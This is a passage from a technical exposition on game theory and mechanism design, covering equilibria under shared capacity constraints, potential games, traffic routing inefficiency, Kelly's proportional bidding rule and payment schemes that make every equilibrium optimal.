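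But (1, 1) is also an equilibrium. If y = 1, player 1 cannot choose a number above 1, and if x = 1, neither can player 2. Each wants to move up to 3, but neither can do so alone. Their total payoff is −8 instead of 0. If they moved up together, they could reach (3, 3) without violating either constraint along the way.

At (1, 1), each player's marginal payoff is 4, so each player's KKT conditions hold with a multiplier of 4 on that player's own constraint. The planner would need two multipliers m₁ and m₂, neither of them negative, such that

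4 = m₁ − 2m₂ and 4 = m₂ − 2m₁.

Adding these equations gives 8 = −(m₁ + m₂), which is impossible. The terms with a factor of 2 appear because a higher x loosens the limit on y and a higher y loosens the limit on x. Player 1 has no reason to count the first benefit, nor player 2 the second.

The same two equilibria remain if both players must respect both constraints. The variational equilibrium is then (3, 3), where all the multipliers are zero. The point (1, 1) is not even a normalised equilibrium, because weighting the players' marginal payoffs leads to the same contradiction.

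Two or more ordinary capacity limits can have a similar effect. Suppose the usual users 1 and 2 share link A, which has a capacity of 6, and users 2 and 3 share link B, which has a capacity of 9. The optimum is (4, 2, 6), with a total value of 64. It uses 8 units of link B, so link B is slack. But (0, 6, 3) is also an equilibrium, with a total value of only 43.5. There, user 2 fills link A, and users 2 and 3 together fill link B. Without link B's limit, user 3 could take 6 units and total value would be 48.

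An analyst can ignore a constraint only after checking that it is slack at every equilibrium, or that it could not create or worsen an equilibrium. This check is easy when there is a single capacity and each user's payoff depends only on their own amount, because if everyone's preferred amount fits at the optimum, nobody has a reason to fill the link further.

The equilibria can also depend on which players must respect a constraint. Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, compare games in which each player respects only their own constraint with games in which everyone respects all of them. They prove that sharing the constraints can add equilibria but never removes any, because an equilibrium of the first game already satisfies every constraint and each player has fewer ways to deviate from it in the second. *Characterizing and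 Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) proves the same result independently.

In one of Braouezec and Kiani's examples, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1's cost is x + y and player 2's is y − x. Player 1 must keep x + y at or below 1, and player 2 must keep it at or above 1/2. If each respects only their own constraint, player 1 always chooses 0, so the only equilibrium is (0, 1/2). If they share the constraints, every pair that sums to 1/2 is an equilibrium, including (1/2, 0), because player 1 may no longer reduce x and leave player 2's constraint unmet.

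The additional equilibria are better here because the total cost, 2y, falls from 1 at (0, 1/2) to 0 at (1/2, 0). Requiring equal multipliers does not help choose between them, because both players have a multiplier of 1 in all of them. *Equilibrium Selection in Data Markets* (2020) finds a similar failure in a market where several buyers pay for the same data. If one equilibrium in that market is variational, so is every equilibrium that differs from it only in the fixed part of the payments.

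Braouezec and Kiani interpret shared constraints as binding agreements, such as treaties in which countries agree to respect each other's pollution limits. Such an agreement can create an equilibrium where none existed. But it needs enforcement, since a country may do better by ignoring the others' limits.

### Multipliers that are not unique

A player's multiplier is not always a single number, so the right test is whether some valid choice of multipliers makes them equal across players. Suppose the capacity is 12 and user 1's equipment can handle at most 6 units. At (6, 4, 2), both this private limit and the shared capacity stop user 1 from taking more. User 1's marginal value of 4 is then the sum of two multipliers, one for each limit, so the multiplier on the shared capacity can be anything from 0 to 4. A program might return private multipliers of 0, 4 and 4 on the capacity even though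 the allocation is optimal, because 4, 4 and 4 are also valid.

The planner's multiplier is still unique in this case, because users 2 and 3 have no private limits and their marginal values fix it at 4. If all three users have private limits, of 6, 4 and 2 units, the planner's multiplier can also be anything from 0 to 4. Extra capacity would add no value because nobody could use it, while losing a little capacity would reduce total value by about 4 per unit. The equilibrium allocation is unique, but a payment based on the multiplier could be anything from 0 to 4 per unit.

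Multipliers are unique when the binding constraints are linearly independent, meaning that none of their slopes is a combination of the others'. User 1's two limits fail this test because both restrict x₁ in the same way. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this condition for agents with quadratic costs and private equality constraints. The equilibrium and its multipliers are unique if no agent has redundant constraints and the matrix of cost interactions is positive definite. The agents share no constraints, so the kind of multiplicity seen in the three-user game cannot arise.

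Non-unique multipliers can also make prices unstable. If the private limits are 6, 4 and 2, the multiplier is 0 when the capacity is slightly above 12 and just over 4 when it is slightly below, even though the allocation barely changes. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies when allocations and multipliers both respond smoothly to small changes in a game. For shared constraints, it analyses "consensus" equilibria, in which all players have the same multipliers. This restriction helps because the other equilibria often form a continuum. Without private limits, raising the capacity from 12 to 12.3 moves the consensus equilibrium from (6, 4, 2) to (6.1, 4.1, 2.1) and lowers the multiplier from 4 to 3.9. By contrast, the non-consensus equilibrium (10, 2, 0) has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it even when the capacity stays the same.

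### Zero multipliers and corner allocations

A binding constraint with a zero multiplier does no harm if the multiplier is zero for everyone. For example, at the borderline capacity of 24, (10, 8, 6) is the only equilibrium. If the capacity falls to 23, the optimum divides the one-unit shortfall equally among the users and yields a total value of about 99.83. There are now many equilibria, but the worst, in which one user bears the whole shortfall, still yields 99.5. The possible loss therefore grows gradually as capacity becomes scarce.

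If the multiplier is zero for only some players, as at (10, 2, 0), those players have capacity that others value more.

Requiring all users to have equal marginal values can wrongly rule out an optimal equilibrium at a corner allocation, where someone receives nothing. With a capacity of 3, for example, the optimum is (2.5, 0.5, 0), and the users' marginal values are 7.5, 7.5 and 6. User 3 should get nothing because its first unit is worth less than what the others would lose. The KKT conditions still hold with a common multiplier of 7.5, since user 3's multiplier can be any number from 6 upwards.

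As with competitive prices, a proof may not cover the edge of the feasible set. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013), in *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition*, use payments to bring prices into agreement in a network where groups of users share content. To simplify the presentation, they assume that at the optimum, at least two groups have a member with a positive allocation on every link. They note that this holds if everyone's first unit is valuable enough. An analyst would need to check separately any network where one group might crowd out all the others on some link.

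### Existence and computation

Rosen's existence theorem requires the feasible set to be convex, closed and bounded, and each payoff to be continuous and concave in the player's own choice. An earlier theorem by Gérard Debreu allows different players to have different constraints, but requires each player to have a feasible choice whatever the others do. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that an equilibrium exists under shared constraints without assuming that the feasible set is convex or that each player always has a feasible choice.

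Each constraint requires a function to stay above a threshold. This function must be concave in each player's choice when the others' choices are fixed. The constraints must also satisfy a constraint qualification, which requires that wherever constraints bind, each player can loosen all of them by moving in some direction.

For example, two players might choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and have to keep (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) between two small positive numbers. The feasible set consists of two separate curved regions, and if x = 1/2, no choice of y is feasible. The new theorem applies here, although neither older one does. If the product only has to be at least zero, the qualification fails at (1/2, 1/2). When x = 1/2, player 2 can choose any y, but if x is slightly higher, player 2 can no longer choose any y below 1/2. The usual existence proof can fail when the feasible choices change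 this suddenly.

The qualification is sufficient but not necessary. In the (1, 1) and (3, 3) example, both equilibria still exist when the two players share their constraints, even though the qualification fails at (1, 1). It fails there because player 1 would have to lower x to loosen one constraint and raise x to loosen the other.

Finding an equilibrium is easiest when the constraints are shared and the feasible set is convex, because standard methods for variational inequalities can then find variational equilibria if the players' marginal payoffs are monotone. *Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) presents modelling software that supports both variational equilibria and equilibria in which multipliers differ between players. For an audit, finding every equilibrium would be more useful. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via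 Vector Optimization* makes this possible in principle by describing them all as the solutions of an optimisation problem with several objectives.

Jordan and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for potential games, in which one function changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player changes their choice. The three-user game is a potential game, with total value as that function. In the algorithm, each player repeatedly adjusts their choice to increase their payoff minus a penalty, which grows without limit as a constraint comes close to binding. From a feasible starting point, the players come within ε of an equilibrium in at most a constant times 1/ε³ steps. Finding a feasible starting point can be very hard when the feasible set is not convex, but in the three-user game everyone can start at zero.

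A penalty of this kind can also affect which equilibrium the users reach. Suppose each user's penalty is −0.1 × ln(unused capacity). The users stop adjusting when each marginal value equals 0.1 divided by the unused capacity, which is the same for all of them, so they end up at about (5.99, 3.99, 1.99), very close to the optimum. If their penalties had different strengths, their marginal values would be proportional to those strengths, and they would end up near a normalised equilibrium with unequal weights.

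## Testing a game whose rules are already fixed

Someone studying an existing market or road network usually cannot change its rules, but can still ask what its equilibria maximise. Equilibria that maximise total value are optimal. If they maximise some other function, the difference between that function and total value helps explain the loss in value and sometimes bounds it.

### Potential functions

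The three users' game without payments is a potential game, because total value changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever user changes their choice. In general, a function P is a potential if, for every player i, all choices xᵢ and yᵢ, and every list x₋ᵢ of the others' choices,

uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = P(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − P(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games under this name in 1996.

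The potential need not be the sum of the payoffs. In the earlier example of a link with a capacity of 30, each unit that user 1 takes creates noise that lowers user 2's payoff by 2. One potential for that game is v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃), which leaves out the noise because user 2 cannot affect it and it does not lower user 1's payoff. Total value is a potential only if each player's payoff equals total value minus a term that the player cannot affect, which is the condition Kulkarni found for the players' stationarity conditions to agree with the planner's.

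Monderer and Shapley also gave a test for whether a potential exists. If each player chooses a number from an interval and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, the game has a potential exactly when, for every pair of players i and j,

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

Player j's choice must affect player i's marginal payoff as much as i's choice affects j's marginal payoff. The condition is necessary because the slope of P in each player's direction must equal that player's marginal payoff, and the mixed second derivatives of a smooth function do not depend on the order of differentiation.

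In a simple Cournot duopoly, two firms with no costs sell the same product. They choose outputs q₁ and q₂, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its marginal profit is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂. Each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's marginal profit by 1, and each extra unit from firm 1 lowers firm 2's by the same amount, so the game passes the test.

To find the potential, start with both outputs at zero, raise firm 1's output to q₁ and then firm 2's to q₂, and add up the marginal profits of whichever firm is moving:

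P = (12q₁ − q₁²) + (12q₂ − q₂² − q₁q₂).

The test depends on the units in which players measure their payoffs. If firm 2 counts its profit in cents and firm 1 in dollars, firm 2's cross-derivative is −100 and firm 1's is −1, so the game fails the test even though neither firm's behaviour has changed. For this reason, *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2006) uses a looser concept, the best-response potential, which requires only that each player's best replies be the choices that maximise P when the others' choices are fixed. The P above still qualifies after the change of units.

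When players have only a few options, one can check loops of switches instead of derivatives. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. From any outcome, the loser can gain 2 by switching. Four such switches return the players to where they started, but a potential would have risen by 8, so none exists. Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives another test, which splits a p-player game into 2ᵖ component games. The original game has a potential exactly when, in every component, all the players whose choices matter have the same payoffs.

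### When every equilibrium maximises the potential

Any x that maximises P is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating would also raise P. The converse requires P to be smooth and concave, and each player's set of options to be convex and independent of what the others choose.

Under these conditions, suppose x is an equilibrium and y is any other list of choices. Since no player can gain alone, (∂P/∂xᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every i. By concavity,

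P(y) ≤ P(x) + Σᵢ (∂P/∂xᵢ)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ P(x),

so x maximises P. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, proves a stronger result that also covers players who randomise.

Three earlier examples each lack one of the conditions, and each has an equilibrium that does not maximize the potential. When two players both receive min(x, y), the potential is concave but has a kink, and (0, 0) is an equilibrium. When both receive 3xy − x − y, the potential is smooth but not concave, and (0, 0) is again an equilibrium. When three users share a capacity of 12 without payments, the potential is total value, which is smooth and strictly concave. But each user's options depend on what the others take, and total value in equilibrium can be as low as 48.

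Indivisible choices cause a similar problem. In Ui's example, both players receive

−x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2.

If they can choose any numbers between 0 and 1, the function is strictly concave and the only equilibrium is its maximum, at (7/18, 4/9). If they can choose only 0 or 1, they play a coordination game in which both receive these payoffs:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
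|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | −2/3 | −1/6 |

Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equilibria, but only (0, 0) maximises the potential. At (1, 1), the players would gain by moving to 0 together, but either would lose by moving alone. If choices were divisible, they could leave (1, 1) in small steps, each of which benefits the player who takes it.

Ui also gives a condition that rules this out for whole-number choices. A step means that one player changes their choice by one unit. For any two outcomes two steps apart, some outcome one step from both must have a higher potential than the lower of their two potentials, or at least as high a potential if the two are equal. In the table, both outcomes between (0, 0) and (1, 1) have a lower potential than either, so the condition fails. The condition always holds when the potential is a sum of concave functions, each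 depending only on one player's choice. Selling capacity in whole units therefore creates no bad equilibria of this kind when there is enough for everyone and the users do not affect each other.

### Games that maximise the wrong function

The Cournot potential is smooth and strictly concave, so the duopoly has exactly one equilibrium, at the potential's maximum, where each firm produces 4 units. Whether this equilibrium is good depends on whose payoffs the planner counts. If the planner counts only the firms, which are the only players, the objective is their joint profit, Q(12 − Q), where Q is total output. If the planner also counts the buyers, the objective is total surplus. Production costs nothing, so total surplus equals the value of the output to the buyers, 12Q − Q²/2.

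| Output of each firm | Joint profit | Potential | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 45 | 54 |
| 4 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 72 |

Each column peaks in a different row. The firms produce more than would maximize their joint profit because each ignores the revenue the other loses when the price drops. They produce less than would maximize total surplus because each holds back output to keep the price up. The same two gaps appear in the algebra, since the potential equals joint profit plus q₁q₂ and also equals total surplus minus (q₁² + q₂²)/2.

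With more firms, the second formula becomes total surplus minus half the sum of the firms' squared outputs. When many firms each produce little, that sum is small and the equilibrium comes close to maximising total surplus. Eleven firms would produce 11 units in total, for a surplus of 71.5, compared with a maximum of 72.

These results assume that the price can become negative when total output exceeds 12. If the price stops at zero instead, profits have a kink there and the game has more equilibria. When each firm produces 12 units or more, neither can raise the price above zero by cutting back alone, so neither has a reason to. These equilibria are the worst possible for the firms, but they maximise total surplus.

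Road traffic has its own potential function. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) begins with an example that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. A very large number of drivers, who together make up one unit of traffic, choose between two roads. The travel time on the long road is always 1. The travel time on the short road is x, the share of drivers who use it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average travel time is 1. If half the drivers took each road, the travel time would be 1 on the long road and 1/2 on the short one, for an average of 3/4.

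In 1956, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten used the KKT conditions to show that such equilibria minimise the total area under the roads' cost curves, with each area measured up to that road's actual traffic. Here that area is (1 − x) + x²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. Total cost is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. The formulas differ because each driver considers the cost of their own trip but not the delay it causes others.

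A marginal-cost toll charges drivers for that delay. On the short road, one more driver slows x others at a rate of 1, so the toll is x. A trip there then costs the driver 2x. The area under this curve is x², so the potential now equals total cost. Half the drivers take each road, and those on the short road pay a toll of 1/2. Including tolls, every driver still bears a cost of 1, so drivers gain only if they get the revenue back in some form.

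Because the two functions differ, an improvement to the network can be harmful. In Braess's paradox, which Roughgarden also describes, drivers choose between two routes. Each has one road that costs 1 and one whose cost equals the share of drivers on it. Traffic splits evenly, and each trip costs 3/2. A planner then adds a free connection that lets drivers use both congestible roads and avoid both fixed-cost ones. Everyone does so, and the cost of each trip rises to 2, while the potential falls from 1.25 to 1. A new road can never raise the minimum of the potential, because the old traffic pattern is still possible, but it can raise the total cost of the pattern that minimizes the potential.

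How bad such equilibria can get depends on how travel time increases with traffic. If it increases in a straight line on every road, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum in any network, so Pigou's two roads are already the worst case. Transport planners often use curves with a fourth power, for which Roughgarden gives a limit of about 2.15. There is no limit for curves in general. If the travel time on the short road is xᵖ with a large p, diverting a few drivers to the long road reduces the others' travel time to almost zero, but in equilibrium everyone's travel time is still 1. These figures assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. For players who each control a whole unit of traffic, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives a limit of 5/2 with straight-line travel times.

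### Kelly's proportional bidding rule

A game can also maximise something without having a potential. An important example is a rule that Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing network capacity. Each user i submits a payment wᵢ, and the link divides its whole capacity C in proportion to the payments. If W is the sum of the payments, user i receives

xᵢ = Cwᵢ/W,

and everyone pays the same price per unit, μ = W/C. The link manager needs only one number from each user and does not have to know anyone's valuation.

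Suppose the users are price-takers, so each treats the price μ as fixed. A user who pays wᵢ expects wᵢ/μ units, so the best payment satisfies vᵢ′(xᵢ) = μ, or vᵢ′(0) ≤ μ if the user pays nothing. The amounts add up to C by construction. Together, these are the planner's KKT conditions with μ as the multiplier, and they are sufficient for an optimum when valuations are concave. With a capacity of 12, the three users would pay 24, 16 and 8 at a price of 4, and receive 6, 4 and 2 units.

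These payments are not a Nash equilibrium. If the other two keep paying 16 and 8, user 1 can cut its payment from 24 to about 15.2. It then receives about 4.7 units instead of 6, but the price falls to about 3.3 and its utility rises from 18 to about 20.5.

At a fixed price, a user who pays a little more gets 1/μ units for each extra unit of money. But the extra payment also raises the price of the units that the user already buys. Differentiating Cwᵢ/W shows that the user really gets (1 − xᵢ/C)/μ units. The condition for a best reply is therefore

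vᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ/C) = μ,

with vᵢ′(0) ≤ μ for a user who pays nothing. Hajek (2002), in *Do Greedy Autonomous Systems Make for a Sensible Internet?*, presents this condition from joint work with Gopalakrishnan. It has the same form as the price-taker's condition, but with a different marginal value on the left. The equilibrium therefore solves the planner's problem for a set of altered valuations:

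ṽᵢ(x) = (1 − x/C)vᵢ(x) + (1/C)∫₀ˣ vᵢ(z)dz.

The derivative of ṽᵢ is vᵢ′(x)(1 − x/C), so ṽᵢ is strictly concave between 0 and C when vᵢ is concave and strictly increasing. Johari and Tsitsiklis show that the game therefore has exactly one equilibrium when there are two or more users. The rule is a good example of why a unique equilibrium need not be optimal.

For the three users, multiplying the condition by 12 gives

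(10 − x₁)(12 − x₁) = (8 − x₂)(12 − x₂) = (6 − x₃)(12 − x₃) = 12μ.

Solving each quadratic, with k = 12μ, gives x₁ = 11 − √(1 + k), x₂ = 10 − √(4 + k) and x₃ = 9 − √(9 + k). These must sum to 12, so k is about 31.4.

| | Users take the price as given | Users foresee their effect on it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | 2.62 |
| Allocation | (6, 4, 2) | (5.31, 4.05, 2.64) |
| Marginal values | 4, 4, 4 | 4.69, 3.95, 3.36 |
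| Payments | 24, 16, 8 | 13.89, 10.60, 6.92 |
| Total payments | 48 | 31.41 |
| Total value | 76 | 75.55 |

User 1 holds back the most because it has the most units to save on. Its marginal value is now higher than the others', so no single multiplier satisfies the planner's conditions. Total value falls by only about 0.6%, but the link manager's revenue falls by about a third, so a manager who relies on that revenue would notice strategic bidding long before the planner did. All three users have higher utility than they would as price-takers.

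Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that the sum of the altered valuations is not a potential for the bidding game, and the cross-derivative test shows that some versions of the game have no potential. Suppose two users share a capacity of 1 and each values it at 1 per unit. User 1's payoff is w₁/W − w₁. Its cross-derivative is (w₁ − w₂)/W³ and user 2's is (w₂ − w₁)/W³. These have opposite signs unless the payments are equal, so this game has no potential. The equilibrium conditions of a game that fails the test may still be the KKT conditions of some other problem, so an analyst should write them out and check.

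Hajek calls the price-taker's reply a "flash" response and the strategic one a "considered" response. A considered response requires more information because the altered marginal value depends on C, so a strategic user who sees only the price and their own payment cannot tell whether to pay more or less. Hajek also suggests that many real users would not try to manipulate the price, and that the flash response is correct in the limit when there are many users and each has little effect.

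A simple game illustrates that limit. A bank offers 10 dollars to n players, who divide it in proportion to what they pay in. Price-takers would pay in 10 dollars altogether. In the Nash equilibrium, the total is 10(n − 1)/n dollars, which is 6.67 dollars for three players and 9.90 dollars for a hundred.

The uniqueness result applies to users who bid directly for a fixed capacity. Hajek describes two networks that buy capacity from a larger network and resell it by the same rule, anticipating how their customers will bid. All the customers have concave valuations, but the game between the two networks has several equilibria.

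### A link with capacity to spare

Kelly's rule also needs scarcity. When the capacity is 30 units and the three users want only 24 in total, any positive payments still distribute all 30, so at least one user receives more than they want and could save money by paying slightly less. If nobody pays, nobody receives anything, and any user could take the whole link for a tiny payment. The game therefore has no equilibrium when users can leave unwanted capacity idle.

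Plaut's special bid deals with the same difficulty in a related mechanism. Johari and Tsitsiklis instead let each user add a request for a quantity. If anyone pays, the requests have no effect. If nobody pays, users get what they requested as long as the total fits within the link's capacity, and otherwise they get nothing. The three users can now pay nothing and request 10, 8 and 6 units. Every equilibrium at this capacity gives all three as much as they want, since anyone with less could again take the whole link for a tiny payment. The rule with requests is therefore optimal when capacity is plentiful and slightly inefficient when it is scarce.

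### How much value the bidding rule can lose

The altered valuations give a quick limit on the loss. If vᵢ is concave and increasing and vᵢ(0) is not negative, ṽᵢ(x) always lies between half of vᵢ(x) and vᵢ(x). Let x* be the optimum and x the equilibrium. Then

½ Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ*) ≤ Σᵢ ṽᵢ(xᵢ*) ≤ Σᵢ ṽᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ).

The middle step holds because the equilibrium maximises the altered total. The equilibrium therefore achieves at least half of the best total value. The same method works for any game whose equilibria maximise a function close to the planner's objective. Roughgarden notes that using it with the traffic potential also gives near-optimal limits.

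Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the loss is never more than 25%. They first show that straight-line valuations are the worst case. The equilibrium conditions depend only on each user's marginal value at the equilibrium, so replacing every valuation with a straight line of that slope does not change the equilibrium. This replacement cannot reduce the share of value lost.

With straight lines, the optimum gives everything to the user with the steepest one. Set the capacity and that user's slope to 1, so that the best total is 1, and let d be the amount that this user receives in equilibrium. Any other user with a positive amount dᵣ must have a slope of (1 − d)/(1 − dᵣ), so total value is

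d + Σᵣ dᵣ(1 − d)/(1 − dᵣ).

For a given d, this is lowest when the other users have equal amounts, and it falls as their number grows. In the limit it equals d + (1 − d)², which is smallest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The worst case has one user who values the link at 1 per unit and many small users who value it at about 1/2. The large user takes only half of the link, because taking more would raise the price of everything it buys, and the small users share the rest. With ten small users who value each unit at about 0.526, total value falls to 0.763, and no finite number of users brings it down to 0.75. With only two users, the loss is at most about 17%.

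Having many users is therefore not enough to justify treating them as price-takers. The worst case has arbitrarily many users, but one of them buys half the capacity. An analyst should check the largest user's share, because 1 − xᵢ/C is close to 1 for every user only if that share is small.

For a single link, the theorem assumes at least two users, whose valuations are concave, strictly increasing, continuously differentiable and not negative at zero. Without the last assumption, a fixed cost could bring the best total close to zero without changing the absolute loss, so the percentage lost could be very large. For networks where users bid separately on each link and may also submit requests, Johari and Tsitsiklis obtain the same 25% bound on the loss, assuming only that valuations are concave, continuous, never decreasing and not negative at zero. The three users meet these conditions if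 they can leave capacity idle, so they are guaranteed a total value of at least 57 out of 76. They actually achieve about 75.6.

The network result holds at every equilibrium, so an auditor can rely on the 25% bound even where uniqueness is an open question. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove uniqueness only in special cases, such as when all links have the same capacity and each user has a single route.

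Plaut's mechanism also shares capacity in proportion to bids but has no such loss, because users bid with tokens that have no other use. On a single link, everyone therefore bids their whole budget. A planner can change the limit on bids so that every equilibrium maximises the product of the users' bandwidths, or any of a family of other goals that favour equality to different degrees. Plaut leaves open whether this is possible for the sum of bandwidths. Token bids also don't reveal how much money a user would pay for more capacity, which the planner needs to know when valuations differ. VCG-Kelly mechanisms keep payments in money and one-number bids, but change the payment rule so that the users' optimality conditions match the planner's.

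## Designing payments so that every equilibrium is optimal

Kelly's rule falls short of the optimum because a user who bids less also lowers the price of everything it buys. A designer can remove this incentive by basing each player's price only on the other players' messages. Economists developed the idea for public goods, where people are especially tempted to understate how much they value the good because everyone gets the same amount, whoever pays.

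### Groves and Ledyard, Hurwicz, and Walker

Suppose three neighbours are choosing the size y of a shared park. Each unit costs 6, and they value the park at 6y − y²/2, 4y − y²/2 and 2y − y²/2. Enlarging the park is worthwhile as long as their marginal values add up to more than 6. The sum is 12 − 3y, so the best size is 2, where the marginal values are 4, 2 and 0. If these were the neighbours' personal prices per unit, all three would want a park of size 2, and their payments would exactly cover its cost. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium. The planner cannot set these prices by asking the neighbours for their marginal values, because a neighbour could pay less by reporting a lower one.

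Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a solution in 1977. Each person i announces a number mᵢ, the amount they want to add to the others' total, and the planner builds the sum, y. With n people and a cost of c per unit, person i pays

tᵢ = cy/n + (γ/2)[((n − 1)/n)(mᵢ − μ₋ᵢ)² − σ²₋ᵢ],

where μ₋ᵢ is the average of the others' numbers, σ²₋ᵢ is their sample variance and γ is a positive constant. So each person pays an equal share of the cost and a penalty for differing from the others, and receives a refund that they cannot influence. A best reply satisfies

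vᵢ′(y) = c/n + γ(mᵢ − y/n).

Summing these conditions over all n people cancels the last terms, so the marginal values sum to c. With concave valuations, every equilibrium therefore has the right park size. This result would be empty if no equilibrium existed, so Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, set out to show that equilibria exist.

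The mechanism can still leave someone worse off than if there were no park. With γ = 1, the three neighbours announce about 2.67, 0.67 and −1.33, and pay 6, 0 and 6. The third neighbour pays 6 for a park that is worth only 2 to them. To prevent this, designers often also require individual rationality, or voluntary participation, which means that every player must be at least as well off in equilibrium as if they had stayed out.

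Leonid Hurwicz met this requirement in 1979. He refined the earlier result by insisting that the Nash equilibria be Lindahl equilibria, as Laffont and Maskin recount in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*. Nobody loses in a Lindahl equilibrium, because each person faces a fixed price and would choose a park of size zero if every larger one would leave them worse off.

In 1981, Mark Walker found a simpler mechanism with the same outcome. Each person again announces one number and the planner builds the sum. The people stand in a circle, and person i pays a price per unit of

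c/n + mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ₊₂,

which depends only on the next two people's numbers. In the park example, the equilibrium numbers are 0, 2 and 0, which give prices of 4, 2 and 0. Person 1 can change the size of the park but not the price of 4, and at that price wants exactly 2 units. The mechanism needs at least three people, because with two, mᵢ₊₂ would be person i's own number.

Walker's prices always add up to c, so the payments cover the cost exactly, even if the neighbours have not reached an equilibrium. Designers call this budget balance. When there is no cost to cover, it means the taxes and subsidies add up to zero. *Efficient Provision of Public Goods* argues that a planner who wants the budget to balance both in and out of equilibrium must use Nash implementation or assume a narrow class of preferences.

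### A mechanism built from the KKT conditions

Walker's rule does not include capacity limits. In the planner's problem, each constraint needs its own price, and that price must be zero if the constraint is slack. Sinha and Anastasopoulos start from the KKT conditions and choose a rule to enforce each one.

Each user i sends a demand yᵢ and, for every constraint that affects it, a price pᵢ that it thinks the others should pay. The planner then applies two rules.

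The first rule sets the allocation. If the demands fit within the constraints, users get what they asked for. Otherwise, the planner scales the demands down until they fit, so requests for 12, 8 and 4 units on a link with a capacity of 12 become 6, 4 and 2. Strictly speaking, the planner moves in a straight line from the demands towards a fixed point just inside the feasible set and stops at the boundary. The designer can place the fixed point as close to zero as they like, and the examples here use zero. For public goods, the planner first averages the demands of everyone who shares the good.

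The second rule sets the tax. For a single link with capacity c, it is

tᵢ = p̄₋ᵢxᵢ + (pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)² + ηp̄₋ᵢpᵢ(c − Σⱼxⱼ)²,

where p̄₋ᵢ is the average price that the other users quoted and η is a positive constant. The first term is the bill for the user's allocation, the second penalises a quote that differs from the others' average, and the third penalises positive prices on a link with idle capacity. In a network, each user pays one such tax for each constraint that affects it.

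| Part of the rules | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| Scaling of demands | feasibility |
| Users may quote only prices of zero or more | non-negative multipliers |
| First tax term | stationarity |
| Second tax term | the same multiplier for everyone |
| Third tax term | complementary slackness |

### Why every equilibrium is optimal

The proof takes an arbitrary equilibrium and shows that it satisfies the planner's KKT conditions. The scaling ensures feasibility for any messages, and the multipliers are nonnegative because the quotes are nonnegative.

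**Equal prices.** If the quotes differ, some user quotes more than the others' average. Lowering its quote to that average would remove the second tax term without raising the third. The first term would not change, because it does not depend on the user's own quote. The user would gain, so all quotes must be equal in equilibrium.

Without the second term, this step would fail. The three users could quote 2, 4 and 6, and so pay 5, 4 and 3 per unit. They would then take 5, 4 and 3 units and fill the link, and nobody would have a reason to change their quote. Total value would be 75 instead of 76.

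**Complementary slackness.** Suppose everyone quotes the same positive price p, but s units are idle. A user who lowers its quote by ε pays ε² through the second term and saves ηpεs² through the third. For a small enough ε the saving is larger, so quoting p with idle units cannot be an equilibrium. Without the third term, all three users could quote 5 and take 5, 3 and 1 units, leaving three units idle, and anyone who quoted less would only incur a penalty.

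**Stationarity.** In equilibrium, user i faces a price p that it cannot change. It wants more if its marginal value is above p and less if it is below. By changing its demand, it can always get slightly more or slightly less. This is obvious when the link has room. When demands exceed capacity, user i receives xᵢ = cyᵢ/Y, where Y is the sum of all demands, and the slope of this amount in yᵢ is

(c/Y)(1 − yᵢ/Y).

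The slope is positive as long as someone else has a positive demand, so a user who asks for more gets more. The slope of the third tax term is zero, because either p is zero or the link is exactly full. So vᵢ′(xᵢ) = p for every user.

The equilibrium therefore satisfies all the planner's conditions, with the common quote as the multiplier. Since the valuations are strictly concave, its allocation is the unique optimum.

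**Existence.** Suppose each user demands its optimal amount and quotes the planner's multiplier λ. However user i alone changes its demand and price, it receives some amount xᵢ and pays at least λxᵢ, because the second and third terms are never negative. Its utility is at most vᵢ(xᵢ) − λxᵢ, which is highest at the optimal amount. This argument covers simultaneous changes in demand and price, so utility need not be jointly concave in the two. The payment rule that subsidised user 1 for quoting a price of 100 failed at this step.

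The mechanism also satisfies voluntary participation. At a fixed price, a user with a concave valuation gains on every unit until its marginal value falls to the price, so it ends up better off than with nothing.

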